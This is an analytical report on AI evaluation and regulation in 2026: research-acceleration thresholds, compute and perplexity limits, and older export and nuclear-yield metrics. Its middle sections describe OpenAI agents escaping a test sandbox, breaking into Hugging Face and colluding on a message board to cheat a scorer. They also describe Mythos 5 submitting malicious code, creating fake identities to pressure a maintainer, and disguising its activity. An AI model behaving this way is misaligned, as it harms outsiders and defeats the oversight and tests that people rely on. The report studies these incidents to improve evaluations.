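Anthropic said in the filing for its share offering, published the same week as METR's assessment, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra replied that METR's findings showed Anthropic had already met it, because progress was about twice as fast as before and AI was probably the main reason it was still that fast.

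The wording of Anthropic's policy gives Cotra some support. The threshold requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling, so a forecast can be enough. It only has to be "plausible" that automation is substantially responsible, and METR thinks this is likely. METR's failure to find a bottleneck is some reason to expect the acceleration to grow. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation would put superintelligence within a year.

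But the policy doesn't apply the word "plausible" to the doubling itself. METR's main estimate is 1.9, and its interval includes values well below 2. Anthropic thought in August that its own figure was more likely too high than too low. The comparison with the pace expected without AI is harder still to meet. Suppose progress is 1.9 times the old pace and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9. Without AI, the pace would be

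1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.18

times the old one. Progress with AI is then 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6 times what it would be without it. At an 80% share, total progress would have to reach about 2.7 times the old pace to meet this part of the July wording. METR's share is a guess, and progress without AI might have slowed instead of rising, which would bring the ratio closer to two. Still, METR's central figures are less favourable to Cotra's conclusion than a headline of "twice as fast" suggests.

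METR's view that the threshold had plausibly been crossed seems better supported than a firm yes or no. Under the 2025 policy, that doubt might have been enough to trigger stricter safeguards, as it was for Opus 4 and biological weapons. Under the current policy, the research threshold is met only "if we determine" that it is, so Anthropic can choose not to declare it met despite the same doubt.

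If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed the threshold, it would have to get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report covering the model. METR had just provided such a review for the section on automated research. If Anthropic had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model, it would also have to delay development as needed until it had a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk. Anthropic could easily conclude that it lacked this evidence, because OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Anthropic's best public model on Epoch AI's index.

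Declaring the threshold met now appears to place a fairly light direct burden on Anthropic, as the company intended when it rewrote the policy. A declaration could still hurt it in other ways. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic had invited METR to examine its data while preparing to sell shares to the public, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down while METR was at work there. Announcing that it had crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration could have alarmed investors and regulators, whatever the policy required. There is no evidence that this affected the decision, but lighter safeguards can't remove that kind of incentive. Giving METR or another outside reviewer the authority to declare the threshold met would do more to address it.

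## The July 2026 hacking tests that went beyond the test

In the summer of 2026, METR also helped investigate what OpenAI's models had done during a hacking test. In July, the models had left their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get information that would help them cheat. Later that month, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which evaluates advanced models, ran a separate test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. No one had asked the models to carry out these attacks, and neither test had a way to score them.

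OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark with 898 tasks. According to Willison (2026), university researchers designed it to measure whether a model can turn a reported vulnerability into a working exploit. OpenAI switched off the filters that block such work in its products because it wanted to know the most its models could do. The models had no direct internet access.

On 8 July some agents, meaning copies of a model working on separate tasks, got past that barrier through a previously unknown flaw in shared software. By 13 July they controlled parts of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI (2026) explained at first that the models were trying to get the test solutions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that the only customer assets the agents accessed were solutions to ExploitGym and a related benchmark.

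METR and Redwood Research read about 1,300 transcripts and found a stranger explanation for the attack on Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board to help each other cheat. Within four hours they had a general method for getting the answers. But they had wrongly concluded from the benchmark's paper that the automatic scorer would fail them for obvious cheating. About 700 agents joined the attack, and the motive that appeared most often in their written reasoning was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it.

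The choice of tasks contributed to this. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the tests were partly meant to compare a new cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, with an older one. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data in the network. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. It deliberately left the filters off and gave the agents internet access, because a capable human attacker would have it too, so Mythos 5 could reach the outside world without having to escape from anything.

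In ten of the runs, an agent did something outside the task. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or 21%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions in one of its 35 runs. These rates are rough, partly because some agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so the runs weren't independent.

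A score for finding the protected data can't show any of this. If a model deceives a stranger and still doesn't find the data, it gets the same zero as a model that gives up. On ExploitGym, a stolen answer can earn the same point as a working exploit unless someone notices the theft.

### What a stolen answer is worth

OpenAI can't conclude from a stolen answer that the model could have written the exploit. On the conditional account of capability, the agent wasn't trying to do the task. But counting every cheated task as a failure could also be wrong, since the agent might have solved the task if it had kept working. An evaluator could leave those tasks out, as SecureBio does with refusals, but that would mostly remove the hardest ones.

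Suppose a model solves 600 of the 898 tasks honestly, cheats on 150 and fails the other 148.

| How the evaluator treats the 150 cheated tasks | Score |
|---|---|
| As successes | 84% |
| Leaves them out | 80% |
| As failures | 67% |

The 67% is the only score the model achieved legitimately. But a developer that wants to rule out a dangerous capability shouldn't rely on it, and would do better to close off the shortcut and run the 150 tasks again. If no model has ever solved 198 of the tasks, someone should also read the transcripts whenever a model scores above 78%, because it has either done something new or cheated.

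Whether cheating is evidence of greater ability depends on how the model cheated. The agents' general method exploited how ExploitGym produces its answers, which is clever but would be little use against a real server. The break-in is stronger evidence. ExploitGym tests known vulnerabilities, whereas the agents found new ones in real systems, without seeing the source code, and combined them into an attack that lasted for days. OpenAI concluded that hacking abilities seen in simulated networks "do apply in real-world settings". That seems right, and an ordinary ExploitGym score could not have established it, because a practice target may be much easier to attack than a company with its own security team.

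So the score is not a valid measure of what ExploitGym was meant to test, but the break-in is evidence of a harder ability. It is less clear which system had that ability, because hundreds of agents shared what they found, some had far larger reasoning budgets than OpenAI's customers get, and they used login credentials that people had left exposed online. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the work, and Greenblatt attributes only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. The break-in therefore doesn't show that one copy of GPT-5.6 Sol could do the same, and a single success isn't enough to establish a success rate.

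### Capability and propensity

A model's capability is what it can do, and its propensity is what it tends to do when nobody has told it to. For an attack that nobody requested, both matter:

chance of a successful attack = chance that the model tries × chance that it succeeds if it tries

A model that tries to cause harm in 1% of runs and succeeds in 90% of those attempts is about as likely to cause harm in a given run as one that tries in half of its runs and succeeds in 2% of those attempts. But when a criminal uses a model, the criminal decides to attempt the harm, so testers concentrate on whether the model would succeed.

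The Hugging Face attack is evidence of both capability and propensity, since the agents chose to break in and succeeded. The AISI case is stronger evidence of propensity than of capability. When a member of the public challenged Mythos 5, it kept up its deception and edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Its most serious attempts failed, but AISI says several cases came close to success and the outcome depended on someone being vigilant.

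One objection is that both groups of models were told to hack something but not where to stop. AISI accepts part of this. It gave no instruction against deceiving people, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. But Mythos 5 behaved the same way in other runs where it had all the instructions it needed, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation.

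Propensity also depends far more on the setting than capability does. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises outside infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products, although the model was just as able to break in. A rate from a capability test with the safeguards off may therefore be far too high for ordinary customers, and OpenAI would be wrong to publish it as if it applied to them.

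Elicitation makes this worse. OpenAI found that agents with more reasoning effort were more likely to probe their environment and join the message board, so raising reasoning effort to get a more trustworthy capability score can also make the test more dangerous.

AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each test. It is also adding live monitoring and checks that the intended solution works. These changes are sensible, but they may make scores slightly less informative about real attackers, who will still have full internet access.

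### The replays

Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", which suggested that it might have thought they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this at AISI by replaying the attack (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

They cut off the record of the run just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and condensed the rest into a summary, as agents routinely do on long tasks to save space. Then they edited the summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They let Mythos 5 continue from there, with another AI system simulating realistic responses to its actions so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, they asked Mythos 5 directly whether the attack was within the rules and whom it would harm.

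After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it attacked anyway. With 16 edits, it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still went ahead in 3 of 25 samples.

Järviniemi and colleagues emphasise those three, which are worrying, but the instruction stopped the other 22, when 16 pieces of evidence had stopped none. In this scenario, Mythos 5 responded much more to being told not to attack than to learning that someone would get hurt. An evaluator could make a model look safe by adding one sentence that a real user might not think to write.

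The mismatch between Mythos 5's answers and its actions matters for testing more generally. Asking a model what it would be wrong to do is easier and safer than watching what it does, but here it would have given the wrong result. Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The finding depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

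The models' reasoning was not very reassuring either. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit thought about real harm. Mythos 5 often found bad reasons to believe that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although plenty of human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues found no clearly invalid arguments that the maintainer was real, and they consider this asymmetry evidence of motivated reasoning.

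In July, Anthropic disclosed three other incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems during tests. It first explained that the models seemed to believe the targets were simulated, but later decided that what Claude said it believed did not justify such a strong claim. Anthropic's tests before release had not warned of misbehaviour this severe. In a simulated exercise based on these incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The 80% is much higher than the 21% in AISI's original runs, but the situations were different, and neither figure is a general measure of Mythos 5's propensity to misbehave.

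All of these replays share the weakness that a model that calls its surroundings simulated is now correct, and attacking a simulated person harms nobody. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend taking such attacks seriously anyway, and for Mythos 5 the case for doing so is strong because it had already done the same thing to real people. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack in the replays, but the researchers think this may be partly because it suspected someone was testing its conduct. They left out GPT-6 Astra because it recognised the simulation too often.

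AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, in an earlier exercise, the model attacked outsiders more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. OpenAI, however, had found it less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions. Both results could be true, since they come from different situations, but a reader who saw only one would get the wrong impression.

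### Hacking in the safety frameworks

Anthropic's safety framework has no threshold that Mythos 5's behaviour could have crossed. The company dropped the reference to cyber operations when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic still tests its models' hacking ability and puts filters on the versions it releases to the public, but a high score doesn't trigger any duty under the thresholds.

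OpenAI's framework tracks cybersecurity, but its levels describe ability. Two models that are equally good at breaking into servers get the same level, even if one never attacks without instructions and the other does so in a fifth of its runs. That makes sense for misuse, since an attacker will give the instructions, but it leaves out much of what went wrong in July.

The timing of the safeguards is also a problem. The Hugging Face attack happened during internal testing, and the model mainly responsible was never going to be released. Only the Critical level requires safeguards during development, and developers have to run hacking tests before they know whether a model has reached that level. OpenAI promised to take the incident to its Safety Advisory Group and shut down the internal model. A simpler rule would be to contain every model in a hacking test as if it were already Critical.

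### A model with less hacking in its training

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried to make its Kimi K3.1 Pro model less capable of hacking. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the model's training, which cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%.

Moonshot had a good reason to try this because it publishes its models' weights, so anyone can download them and run the model without the company's filters.

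The doubling in the share of failed tasks, from 9.5% to 19%, makes the protection look larger than it was. The model still kept 48 of the 57.5 points it would otherwise have gained over its predecessor, or about 83% of the improvement. Much of hacking is ordinary skill at programming and working out how software behaves, which Moonshot presumably did not want to remove.

The lower score could mean that the model lost an ability, or only that it lost facts that a user can easily supply. An evaluator could find out which by rerunning the test with security manuals and web search. Allowing a second attempt at each task would also help, because the score would rise to about 96% if failures were random and independent, but stay at 81% if the model always fails the same tasks because it lacks the knowledge.

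The most important check is to train the model briefly on the kind of material that Moonshot removed, since anyone with the weights can do this. If a few examples brought the score back to 90%, the removal would barely delay a competent attacker. The removal would be a safeguard, at least against people with few resources, if reversing it took a large dataset and weeks of work. Until someone runs this check, evaluators should treat 81% as the minimum that an attacker could get from the model.

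## Compute and perplexity as yardsticks in law and policy

Lawmakers in the EU, California and New York decide which models to regulate mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A model's score on a hacking evaluation is an awkward basis for a law because it depends on the prompts, tools and retraining that the evaluator tries.

Policymakers chose compute because larger training runs had generally produced more capable models. Developers also plan and pay for training runs in advance, so they know roughly how much compute a model will use before it exists, while capability tests can only be run afterward. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute as a first filter to find models that deserve evaluations and a risk assessment, which would then help determine the safeguards each model needs.

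### Counting the operations

The usual estimate for a language model is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. The 6 is made up of about two operations per parameter to predict each token, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. A model with 400 billion parameters that trains on 40 trillion tokens needs

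6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25

operations. This is nearly ten times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and 4% below the 10^26 that California and New York use. With 42 trillion tokens, the total would be just over 10^26. Nobody would expect 5% more text to make a model noticeably more dangerous, but some cutoff is unavoidable if a law is to apply to some models and not others.

California also counts compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the original run, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. A developer that stopped the original run at 40 trillion tokens could therefore still exceed the threshold through later training.

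### What the laws require

Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can try to overturn the presumption with evidence about the model's capabilities. The Commission can also apply these duties to a model below the threshold on other grounds, including benchmark results and the number of users.

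Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish a transparency report when they release such a model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. An analysis for the California Assembly describes these as risks that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

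New York's RAISE Act is similar. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups both laws with a newer one in Illinois because all three deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

| Law | Compute line | Main duties | Where capability evidence comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents | The Commission can use it to add or exempt a model, and the code of practice asks developers for risk levels based on capability |
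| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish a transparency report and, for large developers, a safety framework; report incidents, usually within 15 days | Large developers define their own capability thresholds and summarise their risk assessments |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Developers describe how they assess dangerous capabilities |

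Under all three laws, compute therefore determines which developers are regulated, while much of the judgment about danger is left to the developer. According to the Assembly's analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standards for the disclosures. A developer must explain whether and how it assesses catastrophic risks, but can choose the test, baseline and cutoff.

GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a dilemma in which acting too early may lock in bad rules and acting too late may leave people exposed to serious risks. That is an argument for starting with a law like SB 53, which is meant to produce evidence for later laws while government bodies check what the companies report. This approach depends on the compute threshold catching the models that legislators most need evidence about.

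### Claude models below the line

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had used under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and that many had used "considerably less". This gives reason to doubt that a threshold of 10^26 operations captures all frontier models. A forum thread, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), reports that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic confirmed that Kaplan's figure includes reinforcement learning, so it is comparable with California's count.

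Another writer in the thread, Vladimir Nesov, guesses that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 fell below the threshold and that the Mythos and Fable models exceeded it. If he is right, Opus 4.6 fell below the threshold even though Anthropic had struggled to rule out that it could replace an entry-level researcher.

Anthropic would probably still be covered by SB 53, because a company becomes a frontier developer once it has trained, or started to train, a single model using more than 10^26 operations. But according to the National Law Review, the duty to publish a transparency report applies to each new or substantially modified frontier model, and a Claude model below the threshold isn't one. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, while a company less willing to publish could release a leading model below the threshold without a report. The threshold is therefore better at identifying companies that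 build powerful models than at identifying the models themselves.

The EU's line is more likely to catch these models, because a model could use considerably less than 10^26 operations and still exceed 10^25.

Fixed compute thresholds also become less effective as training methods improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, if a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, developers could reach it a year later with about 3.3 × 10^25.

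| Time since the first model | Compute needed for the same ability | Above 10^26? | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| One year | 3.3 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| Two years | 5.6 × 10^24 | No | No |

At this rate, a new model with the ability could fall below California's threshold after about five months and below the EU's after about 20 months. The sixfold figure is an average across many models, and one company's improvements may take some time to reach its competitors. The figure may also be out of date, since METR has found that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled.

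Compute budgets are growing too, so a fixed threshold can cover more models each year while also missing more of the dangerous ones. Orrick describes the first effect as scope creep. California's Department of Technology has to review the definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. Lowering the threshold sixfold each year would keep it at about the same level of ability. It would also cover universities and small companies, though SB 53's revenue test would exempt them from the heavier duties.

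Kaplan's figures also matter for international agreements. backslashN, who started the thread, points to Plan A, a proposal that would let researchers publish better training methods because governments would monitor every cluster of computers large enough to use them dangerously. If leading models need less compute than people thought, smaller clusters that are easier to hide might be enough. Nesov replies that this depends on which ability is dangerous. If Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take about 10^26. That would provide some protection, but not for long if the sixfold estimate is right.

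### What compute still does well

The best argument for using compute as a yardstick is that its faults are easy to see. Two engineers with the same training records should calculate nearly the same figure, while testers can score the same answers to a virology test differently depending on how they treat refusals. A developer also can't lower the compute figure by prompting its model badly or training it to underperform.

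According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, reviewers considering a replacement for SB 53's compute threshold have to consider whether a company could tell before training that the law will apply to it, how simple the decision is, and whether outsiders could verify it. Most dangerous-capability evaluations fail the first criterion and do poorly on the other two.

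Compute is harder for outsiders to verify than its supporters might hope, because only someone who can inspect the records can be confident of the figure. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of how much compute Anthropic's models used had typically been too high. Nesov had guessed 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 models, which was at least three times too high if they fell below the threshold. He now suspects that he was wrong about their size, the number format they used and the amount of text per parameter.

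The rules for counting compute are also open to dispute. A developer can train a small model on a large model's answers (distillation), and SB 53's definition does not mention the compute that went into the large model. A developer can also give a model more time to reason during use, which improves its answers without adding to training compute. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws on advanced AI relied on the assumption that greater ability comes from larger initial training runs, just as companies were turning to longer reasoning during use.

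Compute is a reasonable measure to use if exceeding the threshold leads only to a notice and some tests, because a false alarm then does little harm. But low compute is weak evidence that a model is safe. A model below 10^26 may have any of the abilities described in the earlier sections, so lawmakers would be mistaken to treat its compute as a reason not to test it.

### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

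On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Perplexity reflects better training methods as well as more compute. Developers measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text.

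If a text has N tokens and the model gave the correct tokens probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity means the model predicted the text better. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or loss, which is about 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

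Pachocki published the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from OpenAI's own software. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A compute threshold would miss any part of this change that came from better methods. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes someone at METR who considers perplexity a much better guide than compute for this reason.

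Pachocki expects further transformative abilities once models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what those abilities will be. He wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models and to challenge the arguments for their safety. He also proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. One condition for crossing them might be having a successor to reading a model's chain of thought.

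That range is narrow. Getting from 0.70 to 0.68 would have taken a developer about 11 months at the pace before 2026, but would take less than seven weeks at the recent pace, so small differences in how companies measure perplexity could decide who has to stop. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI admits its test set is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned the sudden change of pace may be a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is.

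### Objections to a perplexity limit

Kaplan considers perplexity an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be, but he objects to basing a limit on it. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures.

His first objection is that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as assistants. This is a large omission, since OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Mowshowitz notes that perplexity changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A perplexity limit just beyond GPT-4 might have allowed nearly everything OpenAI released in those years.

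Pachocki argues that new and surprising abilities emerge mainly from better prediction, and that reinforcement learning and other methods mostly harness abilities the model already has. That could be true of unexpected abilities, but a regulator worried about a known danger, such as writing exploits, has to consider those methods too, because an attacker gets the finished model.

Kaplan also argues that a limit on perplexity would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems because a model may learn to cheat. Developers could also look for better training methods while they wait. The forum commenter Zach Stein-Perlman similarly argued that if a pause on larger models ends suddenly, perhaps because another country steals the research, developers could use all the improvements they had saved up. He prefers caps on compute, or delays before developers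 use their new models.

Stein-Perlman also objects that perplexity is easy to game. Developers usually want high benchmark scores, but a developer facing a limit would want its model to look worse at prediction. It could multiply every probability by 0.9 and spread the remaining tenth over the whole vocabulary. This would almost never change the model's first choice of token, but it would raise log-perplexity by about 0.1, which is five times the width of Pachocki's range and roughly eight months of progress at the recent pace. An auditor with access to the original model could catch this crude trick, but someone reading a published figure could not.

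In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) replies that perplexity is still harder to game than most plausible alternatives, though he accepts that sabotage on a known test set would be trivial. He agrees that a limit on pretraining alone isn't enough, and he would start by halting all training until companies have agreed on rules.

His own complaint is that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes each token easier to predict. Suppose two models both give a passage a total probability of 1/4,096. If one splits the passage into three tokens and the other into six, their perplexities are 16 and 4. They predict the passage equally well, but the second seems much closer to the limit. Three people replied that OpenAI wasn't making a specific proposal and that adjusting for tokenization was easy. They are right about the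 adjustment, because developers can measure uncertainty per character instead of per token.

Agreeing on the text is harder. OpenAI's code is a sensible test for OpenAI, but a rival may have trained on different kinds of code, and a model already trained on the test text will seem to predict it well. A common limit would need text that no company had trained on, and probably an outside body to keep it secret.

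*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) also proves that the more accurate of two models doesn't always have the lower perplexity. Suppose each question has two possible answers. One model always assigns 99% probability to its chosen answer and is right 80% of the time. Another assigns 60% and is right 70% of the time. The first is more accurate but has a perplexity of about 2.5, compared with 1.9 for the second, because confident mistakes raise perplexity sharply. Differences this large are unlikely between successive models from one developer, and they matter less for tracking the trend than for comparing companies.

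OpenAI's wording leaves room for a limit that uses both perplexity and a capability score and requires a developer to stop when either reaches its threshold. Ho and colleagues offer one way to calculate such a score, by combining many benchmarks on a single scale. The score would detect a jump like the one from GPT-4o to o3, but only after the developer had built the model. Mowshowitz suggests that, as an easier first step, every company publish the trend for its own models, even if outsiders can't yet compare them. That would help people see an acceleration, but not decide where to set a limit.

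### The June 2026 withdrawal of two Anthropic models

The US government has also restricted models without publishing any measure. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June executive order that called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

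The government published no capability test that the two models had failed. It may have had good evidence that was too sensitive to release. The action also shows that a government can respond much faster than a legislature can change a compute threshold. But Anthropic's competitors could not learn from the action what would get their own models withdrawn, and the public could not tell what had changed by 1 July. Anthropic might have fixed a problem, or officials might have changed their minds. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework.

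Mowshowitz makes the same complaint about Anthropic's biological thresholds, but the problem is more serious here because an official could take a product off the market without explaining what result would have kept it there. An advantage of a compute threshold is that an official can't quietly change it for one company.

### Tests that look like standards

Governments could avoid this kind of secrecy by adopting published evaluations. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) warn in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that people already treat these evaluations as agreed standards when they are not.

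Abdu and Jacobs use the US standards agency's definition of a standard as an "agreed-upon way to carry out a technical process", developed by experts and usually approved by a recognised body. The International Organization for Standardization has procedures for voting, balancing the interests represented and dealing with objections. In most industries, people agree on a standard and then test whether a product meets it. They argue that AI companies have reversed this order by writing the tests first, and that the tests then serve as a standard nobody agreed on.

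Abdu and Jacobs point to how both companies and governments talk about evaluations. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made evaluations central to its work. OpenAI cites its evaluations as evidence that it is leading on safety, in areas as different as child protection and elections. Abdu and Jacobs argue that because a test looks technical, designing one can make a company seem like an expert on the social problem it concerns, and can make political choices about whose safety matters look like engineering decisions.

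There is little agreement on cutoffs. On the virology test, for example, OpenAI uses 31% and Anthropic uses 22.1%, and neither company had to persuade anyone else to accept its choice. If a law required developers to report whether a model had passed "the" virology threshold, a model that scored 25% would have passed Anthropic's but not OpenAI's.

Abdu and Jacobs also criticise Anthropic's Dario Amodei for telling a US Senate subcommittee that AI testing was much less developed than testing for cars and aeroplanes, and that governments should fund research on measurement. They read this as a case for delaying regulation and putting industry's technical experts at the centre. Amodei was right about the state of testing, but that doesn't justify delay, because weak tests are also a reason for rules that don't depend on them, such as incident reports and access for outside evaluators.

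Abdu and Jacobs think that making evaluations more like standards would not be enough. Companies have long influenced standards too, by paying for research, filling committees or supporting complicated rules that keep out competitors. Around the 1980s, groups of private firms began to set standards among themselves, which was faster because they left other interests out. Abdu and Jacobs want governments to settle the goals with experts in the harm concerned and the people it would affect before choosing tests.

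METR finds that models' time horizons double every 3.6 months, so a committee that took two years to agree on a test might finish after every leading model could pass it. It would be more practical to agree on the parts that change more slowly, such as what counts as significant help to an attacker, how much elicitation is enough and who checks the result, and let testers replace the questions as models improve. The EU's code of practice is a partial example. Independent experts drafted it, and companies, academics and civil society groups commented, but each developer still defines its own levels of risk.

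*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving outside auditors more of this work. They would see confidential information and choose their own metrics instead of checking only those the company had selected. The paper also describes frontier systems by performance, as those no more than a year behind the best. An efficient Claude model that met this description would be covered regardless of its training compute. But a company could not be sure before training whether its model would qualify, and someone would have to decide which tests measure the gap.

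California may have to make some of these choices soon. In November the state released its next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If the new standards refer to each developer's own thresholds, the state will enforce cutoffs that the companies chose.

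## Two older disputes: supercomputer speed and nuclear test yield

Governments were regulating dangerous technology by a single number decades before they set compute thresholds for AI. From 1991 to 2006, the United States used a computer's speed to decide whether it needed an export licence, and from 1976 the United States and the Soviet Union limited their underground nuclear tests by explosive yield. Officials could calculate a computer's speed from its specifications, but the result was a poor guide to what a foreign buyer could do with the machine. Although yield had a clear physical meaning, for years neither country could measure the other's tests directly.

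### Rating a computer's speed

Weapons laboratories use powerful computers to design nuclear weapons, submarines and aircraft. The US government wanted to keep such machines from countries that might do the same, without blocking ordinary sales. An export official can't see what a computer will run after delivery, so the rules used speed as a proxy. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), a rating for this purpose has to be easy to work out, independent of software, open to government audit and a single number. (The bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that handles export licences.)

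In August 1991 the government adopted Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), which rates a computer in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. Exporters calculated it in three steps. They began with the most arithmetic operations that each processor could do in a second. Then they adjusted this rate for word length, the number of bits in each number the processor works on, because longer numbers take more work:

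adjusted rate = rate × (1/3 + word length / 96)

A 64-bit operation counts in full, since 1/3 + 64/96 = 1, and a 32-bit operation counts as two-thirds. Finally, they added the processors together, with a discount for every processor after the fastest:

CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + C₃ × TP₃ + …

TP was a processor's adjusted rate, and C depended on how the processors were connected. If they shared memory, C was 0.75, so four processors rated at 1,000 MTOPS each came to 1,000 + 3 × 750 = 3,250 MTOPS. In big machines, processors with separate memories counted for less than those that shared memory, and from the 257th onward each counted for at most 30% of its rating. The ratings of computers on an ordinary office network weren't added together, so a hundred of them had the same rating as one.

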